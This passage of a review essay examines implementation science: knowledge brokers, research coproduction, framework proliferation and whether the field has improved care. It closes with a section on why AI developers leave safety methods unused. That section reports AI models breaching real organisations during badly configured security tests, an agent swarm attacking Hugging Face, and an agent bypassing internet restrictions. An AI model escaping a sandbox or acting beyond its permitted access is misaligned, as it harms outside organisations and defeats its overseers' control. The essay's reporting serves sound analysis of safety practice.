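The trial couldn't show whether brokers help. The researchers had wanted 25 organisations in each group and got about 15. By chance, eight of the 14 in the broker group already followed part of the recommendation at the start, against one of the 31 others. The confidence interval for the broker's effect ran from about −7,000 to +7,000 on a scale where 5 would be enormous, so the statistical model had not produced a usable estimate. The trial does show how little managers wanted the help. Only two organisations took part in more than two webinars, and the most common reason for staying away was that they wanted to settle the matter internally. Sarkies and colleagues also cite a trial by Nadia Minian and colleagues in which a remote broker did no better than standard emails at getting clinics to address low mood in patients who were giving up smoking.

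Two randomised trials found no overall benefit from an outside broker, and a third was inconclusive. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of brokers based inside the organisation. Those brokers may still need a receptive employer, since *Creating conditions for effective knowledge brokering* (Burns, Currie and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that brokers achieve little in an unreceptive organisation.

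### Did researchers ask the wrong question?

According to *Mechanism mapping to advance research on implementation strategies*, interviews in the Australian trial also showed that the managers did not accept the evidence about staffing. A broker is supposed to build a relationship, offer evidence and teach people to use it, which assumes that they find the evidence credible.

Some researchers think the evidence-practice gap usually opens when researchers choose a question, long before anyone tries to spread the answer. They argue that researchers and managers work largely apart, and that a study designed by one side alone may measure the wrong outcome, leave out the patients who are hardest to treat, or arrive after the decision has been made. Their remedy is to involve users from the start. Graham and colleagues describe this as one way of running their model, with researchers and decision-makers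 working together from setting the question to applying the result.

In Canada, this approach is called integrated knowledge translation. Researchers work with the eventual users to make the research more valid. *Tapping into the power of coproduction and knowledge mobilisation* treats it as one of three kinds of coproduction, which is a loose term. The other two are public services that rely on citizens' voluntary contributions, and research that treats people's own experience as essential knowledge.

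The equivalent in education is the research-practice partnership, a long-term arrangement in which researchers and a school district choose problems together and work on them over several studies. A researcher who wants to test her own reading programme in ten schools is not in such a partnership, because the schools had no say in the topic. Cynthia Coburn and William Penuel reviewed these partnerships in 2016 and found relatively few studies of what the partnerships achieve.

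In England, the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), the main public funder of health research, began paying in 2008 for regional partnerships between universities and health service organisations, called Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health Research and Care (CLAHRCs). The one in South Yorkshire, to which Field's team belonged, based its work on the Knowledge-to-Action cycle. Another study of a CLAHRC found that the partners chose research topics through old relationships of trust, forums for negotiation and formal workshops for reaching agreement. Only the workshops produced something new, namely two jointly designed projects that won funding.

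That example comes from Baxter, Bearne and colleagues (2024), *The effectiveness of knowledge-sharing techniques and approaches*, who searched for NIHR studies in which researchers and users shared knowledge in both directions. They found 17. Seven gave examples of new knowledge, but only one reported a change in practice. In that study, nurses spent between six months and two years working in a team that helped wards to apply research. One nurse took ideas back to her ward, which afterwards referred more patients to nutrition specialists than similar wards did. One change in practice from 17 studies is a small result, but researchers in most of the other studies never looked for such changes, so those studies are not evidence that partnerships fail.

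### The case against partnership

Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019), in *The dark side of coproduction*, argue that enthusiasm for coproduction exceeds the evidence for it. Funders and universities urge researchers to coproduce, but there is little agreement on what coproduction is, what it should achieve or how best to do it. *Co-Develop-IT! Unifying Methodological Guideline for the Co-Design, Development, and Evaluation* (2026) lists the drawbacks they identify. Partnership takes more time and money, puts emotional and professional strain on both sides, and creates conflicting expectations. It can also damage a researcher's credibility, and the compromises it requires can weaken the research.

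Those last two drawbacks could do most harm to a study's independence. A health authority that has helped to design a programme, and to choose the outcomes for judging it, has reason to prefer a favourable result. Without suppressing anything, it can steer the study towards questions whose answers will not embarrass it. Researchers who need the authority's goodwill for their next grant have little reason to object. A partnership that spends a year agreeing on a question may also miss the decision it was meant to inform.

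Oliver and colleagues think researchers can keep using coproduction, but should state which outcomes they want and for whom, choose methods suited to those outcomes, and evaluate the results. This is reasonable advice, but small projects often can't afford to follow it. *Coproducing COVID‐19 Health Information Resources* describes a project that wrote leaflets with older people from minority ethnic communities in Britain and had no money left to find out whether the leaflets helped.

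*Lost in the shadows*, a published reply to Oliver and colleagues, argues that they define coproduction so broadly that it covers almost any collaboration. It also objects that they apply worries about researchers working with professionals to work with patients and marginalised people, where the risks differ, and that they blame coproduction for bad practice that academic pressures encourage. Its most important objection is that they judge coproduction mainly as a way to get research used, and neglect the democratic argument that people should have a say in research that affects them. If that argument is right, a trial showing no gain in uptake would not settle whether to involve patients, though it would be a good reason to stop promising hospitals that partnership will close the evidence-practice gap.

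The evidence on costs and benefits is mixed. *Co-production and conservation physiology*, from research on wildlife, argues that partners can share costs that none of them could bear alone, and that a project survives the loss of a key person when several organisations hold its knowledge. *Co-Develop-IT!* cites moderate-quality evidence that jointly created programmes for people who already have a chronic disease have their intended effect. But showing that joint creation made these programmes better would require comparing them with programmes that experts designed on their own.

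### Separating partnership from enthusiasm

People who join a partnership are usually keen on research already, and they would probably have used more of it anyway. Evaluations also often rely on data from these same people. *A mixed-methods approach to understanding partnership experiences and outcomes* evaluated a Canadian funding scheme for rehabilitation partnerships using the funded researchers' and clinicians' own accounts of how their projects had turned out. Studies of brokers have a similar problem with who takes part. Bornbaum and colleagues describe a study of three health departments in which staff who worked closely with a broker gained knowledge and skills, but those staff may have been the ones who most wanted to learn.

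Randomising organisations that have all volunteered deals with part of this. Suppose 60 hospitals apply for a partnership and 30, chosen at random, get one. The other 30 get ordinary research of the same value on a topic that researchers choose, with the same amount of staff contact. Both groups are keen, so a difference between them would come from the partnership. Outsiders would have to judge whether practice changed, using records rather than interviews with the partners. They would need to follow the hospitals for several years because joint research takes that long to produce results.

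A second study could directly test the claim that users choose better questions. Hospital managers and researchers would each submit a list of topics, and the funder would draw lots to decide which ones to pay for. Independent teams would carry out all the studies and publish the results in the same way. If the managers' topics led to more change than the researchers' topics in hospitals that had taken no part, the managers had chosen better questions, because enthusiasm for a partnership could not explain the difference there. If the managers' topics did better only in the hospitals that had proposed them, the benefit would come from taking part, and a health service would have to pay for each hospital to do so.

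## Has implementation science improved care?

Trials show that particular strategies, such as audit and feedback, improve care a little. It is harder to say whether the field as a whole, including its frameworks, interviews and training programmes, has left patients better off. There appears to be no estimate of how many illnesses or deaths implementation science has prevented. Some of the sharpest doubts about its benefit to patients come from people who work in the field.

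In *Promises and pitfalls in implementation science from the perspective of US-based researchers*, Beidas, Dorsey and colleagues (2022) held a "pre-mortem" for their own field, in which they imagined that it had failed and worked out why. The ten participants included Byron Powell, who led the work on the ERIC list of strategies, and Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, who led the work on FRAME. First on their list of imagined failures was that the field had not improved the health of the population or made it fairer. They found only a few cases of broad impact in the literature. Their example was patient safety checklists, which have a mixed record, as the Ontario study showed. They suggested that many studies find no effect, that effects take years to appear, and that universities reward papers and grants rather than broad impact. Because participants were asked to imagine failure, the exercise is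 evidence of what experienced insiders worry about rather than proof that the field has failed.

### Too many frameworks

In 2012 Tabak and colleagues reviewed 61 models of how research spreads and gets used, and found that they overlapped extensively, according to *The struggle of translating science into action*. Beidas's group put the number of published frameworks at 150. *The 10-year anniversary of the dissemination and implementation models in health* (Rabin, Ford and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that helps researchers choose a framework. The site listed about 70 in 2014 and 117 by June 2025. These counts follow different rules, so they don't give a growth rate, but people clearly kept writing new frameworks after CFIR's attempt in 2009 to merge earlier theories into one list.

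Having many frameworks would do little harm if researchers chose carefully among them, but Birken, Powell and colleagues (2017) concluded that people often choose haphazardly, or use whatever is convenient or familiar. Their paper, *Criteria for selecting implementation science theories and frameworks*, surveyed 223 implementation researchers and practitioners in 12 countries, who named more than 100 theories they had used. Given 19 possible reasons for choosing a theory, 58 per cent picked its level of analysis, such as individuals or organisations, 53 per cent picked empirical support, and a third picked popularity or endorsement by authorities. Only 15 per cent picked falsifiability, which normally means that evidence could prove a theory wrong. That figure is hard to interpret, because the survey defined falsifiability as the "ability to be supported with empirical data", which is closer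 to the opposite.

There is evidence that researchers misapply the frameworks they choose. For example, some studies claimed to measure a programme's reach but compared participants with one another, which cannot show how many people the programme missed.

Projects need different tools, which is a good reason to have several frameworks but probably not more than a hundred. A checklist of barriers cannot replace an evaluation framework, for example, and Beidas's group values recent frameworks that pay more attention to health inequality.

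A more important question is whether using a framework improves results. Use has grown: in the reviews that Birken and colleagues cite, 23 per cent of evaluations of guideline rollouts from 1966 to 1998 used a theory, compared with 47 per cent of studies of spreading guidelines to doctors from 2006 to 2016. But this growth doesn't show that frameworks help, because researchers have another reason to use them. Rabin's group says that reviewers expect a framework in a grant proposal and often mark a proposal down if it lacks one or uses one badly.

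*Implementation of a fully virtual enterprise-wide clinical evidence-based suicide prevention program*, from the VA health system, makes the usual argument for frameworks, that combining one with strategies aimed at the barriers makes success more likely. The trials of tailoring modestly support the claim about strategies. They provide little evidence about frameworks, because teams can look for barriers without one. Raudasoja's review of efforts to cut low-value care found no credible benefit from basing a programme on theory. A direct test would give teams the same innovation, budget and expert help, and randomly assign half to plan with a framework and half to rely on their own judgement.

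### Barrier studies that lead nowhere

Wilson, Aarons and colleagues (2024), who edit the field's two main journals, say in *Revisiting the scope and expectations of Implementation Science and Implementation Science Communications* that there are now thousands of descriptive studies of barriers and facilitators. They say many authors ignore the earlier studies, even where reviewers have already summarised them, and they call the result duplication and "research waste". They also criticise analyses that only sort interview remarks under a framework's headings.

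*Implementation Science* no longer considers single studies of barriers. Its sister journal still does, but wants them to be based on theory and fill a gap in the evidence, and ideally to cover several sites or follow one over time. The editors say they rarely receive the studies they most want, such as trials that compare one strategy with another. Similarly, 80 per cent of respondents to Birken's survey had used theories to identify barriers and facilitators, but only 59 per cent had used them to help choose strategies.

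A fair defence of barrier studies is that a hospital needs to know what is stopping its own staff, even if a hospital in another city has published a similar list of barriers. But the hospital can use its findings without publishing them. Beidas and colleagues also suggest drawing the likely barriers from existing reviews and local data, then quickly working out which matter most.

Incentives probably explain much of the imbalance. A researcher can finish a barrier study with a few dozen interviews, but a trial comparing two strategies may need dozens of clinics, and universities count publications from both. The editors have made one kind of paper harder to publish in one journal, but this will help only if funders also pay for more trials.

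Probably the most uncomfortable criticism is that implementation researchers have recreated the gap between research and practice that they set out to close. Beidas and colleagues say that researchers often design a strategy for the largest theoretical effect and end up with something too complicated or expensive for an ordinary clinic, which may also struggle to get training in it. By the time a study is finished, the clinic may have new priorities or a newer treatment. Implementation researchers have for years told treatment developers to plan for real clinics from the start, and Beidas and colleagues admit that implementation researchers should do the same.

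Their remedies include simpler strategies that clinics can pick from a menu, and researchers whom a health system employs to answer its own questions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, quickly worked out five strategies for getting staff to turn patients onto their fronts, which eases symptoms. Beidas and colleagues cite this for its speed and do not report the effect on patients. They also concede that poorly funded services, such as public mental health clinics, probably cannot employ researchers.

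### Does the field make predictions?

Fixsen, Van Dyke and Blase (2024) answer the question in their title, *Is implementation science a science?*, with "Not yet". They argue that a science advances by making "if this, then that" predictions, testing them and discarding the theories that fail. Their Google Scholar search for "implementation science" returned nearly 500,000 results for 2005 to 2024. They predict that no more than one paper in any random hundred will contain an explicit if-then statement about its purpose, and they invite readers to check.

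The test is too strict, because a study can examine a clear prediction without using those words. Each trial in Cochrane's review of audit and feedback tested whether clinicians who got feedback did better than those who did not. But such trials are a tiny part of the literature, and Fixsen and colleagues are right that a list of barriers contains no predictions.

Fixsen and colleagues want more rigour, including standard strategies, minimum fidelity scores and much less tailoring. This conflicts with the remedy proposed by Beidas's group, who think the field has worried too much about looking like a legitimate science. Fixsen's group cites a study of more than 4,000 households in Bangladesh, where community health workers promoted clean water, sanitation, handwashing and better child nutrition. The researchers had set a fidelity target of 80 per cent in advance. After three months fidelity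 was between 30 and 60 per cent, so they changed how they supported the workers, and it rose to between 86 and 93 per cent.

This is a strong argument for measuring delivery early, while there is still time to correct it. It is a weaker argument against tailoring, because the study did not compare a standard programme with a tailored one, and minimum scores can leave room for adaptation, as they did in the INTERCARE nursing homes.

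### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Ross Brownson and colleagues, in *So what?*, call it "difficult, if not impossible" to attribute a health gain solely to implementation science. If more heart patients in a region start to receive beta-blockers after researchers introduce feedback for doctors, the increase could also be partly due to a new guideline, a lower drug price or an insurer's decision to reward the drug's use in the same years. A trial can isolate the effect of one feedback programme by comparing similar hospitals with and without it, but no one can do this for the field as a whole, because its ideas have reached every comparable health service. Benefits may also appear long after a research grant has ended, when nobody is collecting data.

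National trends are little help in judging whether implementation science has improved care. The American figures on outpatient and preventive care show no sign of a large effect, but care might have been worse without the field. The field is also small. According to Brownson and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health spent about 1.75 per cent of its budget on dissemination and implementation research in the 2023 financial year.

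There is also no good evidence that research now reaches practice faster. Brownson and colleagues cite a study by Khan and colleagues in which five cancer-control practices took an average of 15 years to get from publication to implementation. Advice to quit smoking took 13 years and mammography 21. Trinkley, An and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to advance implementation science*, describe an average of 15 years as a modest improvement on earlier estimates. But Balas and Boren's own estimate, from the chapter behind the 17-year figure, was 15.6 years and covered different practices, so the difference of a few months is not evidence of progress.

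Other large figures cited in this debate do not measure the effect of implementation research. Brownson and colleagues cite an estimate that expanding ten community-level interventions in five East African countries could prevent about 75,000 child deaths. This shows the size of the gap between evidence and practice, which is a reason to do the research but not evidence that the research closes the gap. They also cite a return of 231 to 1 in medical costs from 30 years of tobacco control in California. That return came from the tobacco policies, and nobody has worked out how much of it depended on research into implementing them.

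### What researchers propose to count

Funders increasingly want proof of benefit. In *Introduction to the JCTS special issue*, an editorial in the *Journal of Clinical and Translational Science*, Stevens and Facelli (2026) argue that researchers must now measure their impact. They recommend the Translational Science Benefits Model, which sorts the results of research into clinical, community, economic and policy benefits. A team that had persuaded a state to pay for a screening programme could record that as a policy benefit, even if the team had published little.

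The model widens what researchers report, but it does not show what caused a benefit, since the state might have paid anyway. Stevens and Facelli also endorse treating implementation outcomes, such as adoption, as early signs of wider impact. This would take few resources, but it relies on the assumption, seldom tested, that better uptake leads to better health.

Brownson and colleagues want to change incentives by having funders require plans for getting results used and universities consider public benefit when they hire and promote. They acknowledge that people tend to measure what is easy, that standard measures could discourage unusual work, and that researchers who answer to society also expose themselves to political pressure. Beidas's group makes the most useful proposal for judging the field, which is to include routine health records and costs in studies of implementation strategies.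 A trial that did this could show whether a strategy made patients healthier and how much it cost.

There is little sign that the field has settled on a way to do any of this. In *The Future of Implementation Science for Public Health and Healthcare*, a commentary on a 2024 conference in Geneva, De Geest, Signorell and colleagues (2026) still called for standard measures of impact, cost-benefit analyses and more dialogue with sceptics. They quote a panellist who asked, "How can we survive without implementation science?", a question such analyses would have to answer.

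### Programmes that did spread

Supporters can point to large programmes that reached millions of people. The table sets out four of the examples that Brownson and colleagues use.

| Programme | How far it spread | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid HIV treatment | By 2018 most patients in high-prevalence parts of Africa started drugs within days of diagnosis | Studies of new workflows, training and incentives; a World Health Organization recommendation in 2017 |
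| Brazil's Family Health Strategy, which sends health workers into homes | 265,000 community health workers, covering 67 per cent of the population | A place in the national primary care system since 1994; two decades of research on results |
| PEPFAR, the American programme to pay for HIV treatment abroad | Many countries with high rates of HIV | Federal money, effective advocacy and support from both political parties |
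| Removal of lead from petrol | Worldwide by 2021 | Regulation, which many countries began in the 1970s |

HIV treatment is the best evidence that implementation science has improved care. Clinics in Africa used to require several counselling sessions before a patient could start the drugs, and American clinics waited for laboratory tests. Once trials had shown that early treatment helped patients, researchers tested how clinics could start it sooner. Several studies of faster starts appeared in 2015 and 2016, the World Health Organization changed its advice in July 2017, and clinics followed within about a year. Brownson and colleagues claim only that the studies led to this policy "in part", which seems right, because the new evidence on the benefits of early treatment also supported the change.

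The other three began before the journal *Implementation Science* appeared in 2006. PEPFAR started in 2003, according to WashU's *Closing the research-practice gap*. Researchers can describe its success in the field's terms, such as outside financing and strong leadership, but that does not mean implementation research produced it. Brownson and colleagues also picked their examples because they had succeeded. To judge whether the field's methods raise the odds of success, one would also need to know how often programmes that used them failed.

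These programmes all have money or legal force behind them on a scale that no training course or feedback report can match. Brownson and colleagues accept that policy has a profound effect on health and that researchers have neglected how governments carry it out. If the largest gains come from laws and budgets, that neglect may have limited the field's impact more than the number of its frameworks has.

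### Whose evidence, and whose interests?

Some social scientists object to the field's starting point. *The Cultural Politics of ‘Implementation Science’* (Boulton, Sandall and Sevdalis, 2020) describes the field as an offshoot of evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials and systematic reviews above other kinds of knowledge. Implementation researchers have adopted interviews and observation from the social sciences. Many social scientists developed these methods because they doubted that anyone can study human meaning and values the way chemists study compounds. Boulton and colleagues argue that implementation researchers use the methods without sharing that doubt.

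Researchers risk treating the evidence as settled and everything around it as an obstacle. For example, the Australian hospital managers did not accept the research on weekend staffing. In CFIR, their view would count as a low rating for the evidence base, and the natural next step would be to find a strategy to change their minds. But the managers may have known something about their wards that the trials had missed, and researchers have little reason to check when the framework classifies disagreement as a barrier.

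Boulton and colleagues also ask whose interests a rollout serves. A guideline can make care more consistent, but it can also add paperwork, shift power from staff to managers or create a market for whoever sells the product. They suggest that frameworks should prompt people to ask about these effects, but they don't measure how often such harms occur.

The field has partial answers to its critics. It studies how to abandon practices that do not work, it allows for local adaptation, and Wilson and colleagues now encourage authors to report unintended effects, such as unequal access to care. Beidas's group shares some of the critics' concern, warning that insisting on formal evidence can override what communities know about their own needs. But the critics need a way to tell justified resistance from unjustified resistance. Staff who skip hand washing also have reasons, and their patients still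 catch infections. Usually the best way to settle such a dispute is to look at what happens to patients, which requires the kind of measurement that proponents of evidence-based medicine favour.

### Can AI speed it up?

Much of the field's work is slow because people have to conduct interviews and read the transcripts. Trinkley's group proposes using artificial intelligence for both jobs. Chatbots could run many interviews or focus groups at once, and software could sort the answers into themes. Other programs could search medical records for reasons clinicians depart from guidelines, or estimate which clinics are likely to drop a new practice.

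There is little evidence so far. In one comparison that Trinkley and colleagues cite, software found the main themes in a set of texts, but people were better at catching the finer points. Current language models may do better than the tools in that study, but this needs to be tested. The finer points can determine what a team does next. At site C in the MOVE! study, the backlog that made the programme a low priority also gave its coordinator an argument for more staff. Software that recorded only "low priority" would have missed that argument.

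Trinkley and colleagues also set out the risks. Medical records contain less about people who seldom see a doctor, so a program trained on records may give poor advice about them. Another suggestion is to add artificial data that imitate real survey answers, but a program cannot learn from such data anything the original survey missed. Software could judge a hospital's culture from staff emails, which the staff might reasonably regard as spying. If a program cannot explain why it expects a clinic to fail, the manager does not know what to fix.

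Fontaine, Michie and colleagues (2026), in *AI Methods for Implementation Science (AIM-IS)*, plan to write guidance for these uses. They will review published examples, interview researchers and practitioners, have experts revise a draft, and then test whether people can follow it. Susan Michie also led the work on the Behaviour Change Wheel. The team describes further risks, such as users trusting the output too much, programs becoming less accurate as conditions change, and nobody being clearly responsible for noticing when this happens. The project has published only its plan, so it cannot yet show whether AI improves the choice of strategies.

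Faster analysis would shorten only part of the work, because clinics would still need months to change their routines and researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients benefited. Studies that consist mostly of interviews and coding are the easiest to automate, so unless journals become stricter, the most likely early result is more studies of barriers to adoption.

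## Why do AI developers leave safety methods unused?

AI developers also have an evidence-practice gap. They can already use safety methods such as red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and independent testing before release. The joint statement *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It adds that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them and are held accountable when they don't.

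That is an expert judgement, and nobody seems to have measured the gap as McGlynn's team did for medicine. The gap is also harder to define in AI safety. Trials had shown that beta-blockers save lives before anyone complained that doctors were not prescribing them, but few AI safety methods have evidence of that kind. A developer who skips a safety method may be careless, or may reasonably doubt that it works.

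### What 161 studies found

Most research on developers' behaviour concerns responsible AI, meaning companies' work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of their products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that all collected data from people who work on AI in companies.

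They found progress. Up to 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias usually did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Since 2023, studies have described specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and, at some companies, performance targets that include documentation. Teams now use and customise fairness toolkits (software for measuring bias), which few practitioners had heard of a few years earlier.

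Most of this evidence compares one group of people with a different group interviewed later. As companies hired specialists, researchers had more specialists to talk to, which could make progress look larger than it was. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but these were their impressions, and people can take an issue seriously without acting on it.

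The obstacles have changed less.

| Obstacle | Studies reporting it | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Low priority, with too little staff, time and money | More than 120 | Teams must test for bias within the product team's schedule, so they make only superficial checks |
| Too little expertise or training | More than 120 | Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant |
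| Tools and guidelines that do not fit the work | More than 100 | Toolkits check a model's outputs but give little help with earlier choices about data |

The second row tempers the good news, because a company can adopt a toolkit and still learn nothing reliable from it. Start-ups have the most trouble finding time and money. In Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, 26 practitioners whose work spanned 23 countries similarly said that fairness often came after model performance, deadlines and missing features.

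These counts show how often researchers heard about an obstacle, not how much it matters. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments. An interviewee who blames a lack of time may be right, but a lack of time is also easier to admit than a lack of interest. The literature has the same weakness as the barrier studies that the editors of *Implementation Science* stopped accepting. Deng and colleagues likewise urge researchers to stop listing known problems and start testing remedies.

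Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which makes one of the toolkits they discuss, and all nine had published studies of this kind before. The review is hardly flattering to companies, but its account of the toolkits' success should be read with some caution. It also gives inconsistent figures for the share of studies with American participants, around 80 per cent in one passage and 38 per cent in another. Asia is barely represented, with nine studies.

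Practitioners told researchers what persuades their managers: methods that take less effort, the long-term value of a good reputation, customers who ask for safer products, and the law. European practitioners often first learned about these issues through data protection rules, and some teams have used laws not yet in force to get funding. Legal pressure can also lead companies to add committees and paperwork without changing the product, and Deng's group suspects this is already happening.

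### Developers, product managers and sceptics

Many companies do not train their own models but adapt a pre-trained model built by somebody else. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 developers who work this way and surveyed another 86. In the survey, 96 per cent rated checking the data behind a pre-trained model as very or extremely important. Yet only three of the 18 interviewees described examining data at the start to understand the risks, while 14 described testing the model later. Some of that testing was limited. One developer picked a few questions at random and looked at whether the answers seemed safe.

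The survey also asked which obstacles respondents recognised:

| Obstacle | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Models are hard to interpret | 87% |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 86% |
| No adequate tests or benchmarks | 85% |
| Too few staff | 83% |
| Unclear safety policies | 79% |
| Too little money and time | 74% |
| Safety measures make the product perform worse | 64% |

A list like this cannot show which obstacle to remove first when respondents agree with almost everything. The interviews are more informative. One developer's company banned "untrusted" third-party software without defining the word, so staff had to decide for themselves. Eight of the 18 relied on the reputation of the company that made the model.

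They may have had little else to rely on. Poor documentation and lack of staff tied for the highest average score in Gao and colleagues' survey. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its purpose, would help a customer who wants to build on a model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the most capable models do not currently give customers one. So part of what looks like neglect by the smaller company results from what its supplier does not provide.

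Engineers tend to see the product manager as the person who decides what gets built and released. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in related jobs about generative AI. Of those surveyed, 46.9 per cent had taken steps to protect data privacy, 25.4 per cent had audited an AI tool and 14.2 per cent had done red teaming or similar testing. About a fifth had taken none of the steps listed in the survey.

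The 14.2 per cent figure is not the share of products that companies red-team, because fewer than half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, the study included people who only used a chatbot at work, and a respondent's colleague may have done the testing. But some interviewees at larger companies had taken no action because they assumed another team was dealing with it. Others said that promotion depended on releasing products. The most common complaint, from 77 per cent of respondents, was that nobody had made clear what responsible use meant.

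Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to have done red teaming. Smith and colleagues describe some practices as up to fourteen times more likely under good conditions, but their figure of 14.44 is an odds ratio. If 5 per cent of staff did red teaming without a policy, that ratio would imply about 43 per cent with one, less than nine times as many. The estimate also depends on the roughly 43 respondents who had done any red teaming. The policies may have prompted the red teaming, or companies that already cared about testing may have been more likely to write policies.

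Clear rules do not always get developers to use safety methods. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team had produced templates and training and coached staff through them. Data scientists mostly ignored this help. One skipped the template's sections on fairness and testing. Another, asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that the project had none. One team filled in the forms after finishing the work, to satisfy clients. The researchers suspect that news stories about race and gender had led staff to think responsible AI did not cover other kinds of harm.

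As a remedy, the researchers then used a language model to write short, surprising stories about harm that each practitioner's own system might cause. In one story, software that schedules repairs learns to neglect a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary stories, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. This is stronger evidence than another list of barriers because it compares two versions of a remedy. But the test measured attention during a study session, and Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only for early signs of a change in attitude. It is unknown whether anyone later altered a model.

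### The companies that train the most capable models

Very little of this research took place at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to such companies, and most of the studies they reviewed do not focus on generative AI. These companies employ people who invent safety methods, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for leaving the methods unused. The evidence about their reasons comes from their own announcements, press reports and remarks by staff.

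Developers do adopt safety methods that also help sell their products. One example is training on human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. Researchers intended this as a safety technique, and it made chatbots a successful product. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in a research training programme, uses this example to show how hard it is to separate safety research from other work, since the product's success paid for more powerful models.

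The essay is mainly about why companies might keep safety research to themselves. A company may want to be the only one with a reputation for safety, or to be ready before its rivals when the law tightens. If a method works but costs too much to use, publishing it may lead people to ask why the company hasn't adopted it. Companies may also leave research unpublished for innocent reasons, such as the effort of writing papers, or good ones, such as the risk of helping attackers. The author thinks the innocent reasons probably explain most unpublished work and calls parts of the argument speculative.

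Current and former OpenAI staff disagree about how much of its safety research stays private. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, who works there, said that most of its research on catastrophic risks was published, though he allowed that colleagues might face more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing on such risks. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers described a fairly free policy that weighs the benefits of publishing against its drawbacks. These accounts are too few to show how common it is to withhold safety research. A developer may also use an unpublished method on all its own models, but competitors can't adopt a method they haven't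 heard of.

Competition appears more directly in Anthropic's own rules. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Because the new condition refers to rivals, it is unusually clear evidence of a competitive motive. However, it shows that Anthropic dropped a promise, which is different from abandoning a safety practice.

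Six months later Anthropic did pause some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Isolating a system under test is a familiar precaution, so the break-ins look like the result of a known method badly carried out.

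OpenAI reacted similarly to its own incident. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It delayed its largest planned run of one kind of training until 28 August.

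On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed a restriction on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other work involving tools with its most capable models. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned a release planned for October.

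These decisions suggest that an incident can make a company accept costs that a policy did not. Delaying a product is expensive, so the pauses were more than publicity. But most of what is known about them comes from the companies, and a pause gives staff time to add safeguards without showing which ones they have added. The September breach came after OpenAI had announced tighter rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff had not yet applied the new safeguards, had applied them badly, or had applied them properly and found them inadequate.

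Law has had less time to influence these companies. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies may be preparing for it, as ordinary firms did for European rules, but it cannot yet have penalised anyone for leaving a safety method unused.

The newest commitment is to embed outside evaluators in the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to it without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. In Proctor's taxonomy an intention already counts as adoption, but a pledge does not show that an evaluator has started work, what that person may see, or whether anyone must act on the findings. Deng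 and colleagues point out that evaluators are not truly independent when a company pays them, because it chooses what they assess and sets the terms.

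## Which of these tools could diagnose the problem in AI companies?

An AI company's problem with a safety method may be that nobody has shown the method works, that the company has not adopted a method that does work, or that it has adopted the method but carries it out badly. Anyone using Proctor's taxonomy of implementation outcomes has to settle which it is before looking for barriers, because a lack of evidence that a method works is not an implementation problem.

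| State of the method | Example in AI safety | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven | Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a way to prevent harm | Research on whether it works |
| Proven but not adopted | Human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help | A search for barriers to adoption |
| Adopted but badly delivered | Isolating a model from the internet during security tests | A search for faults in delivery |

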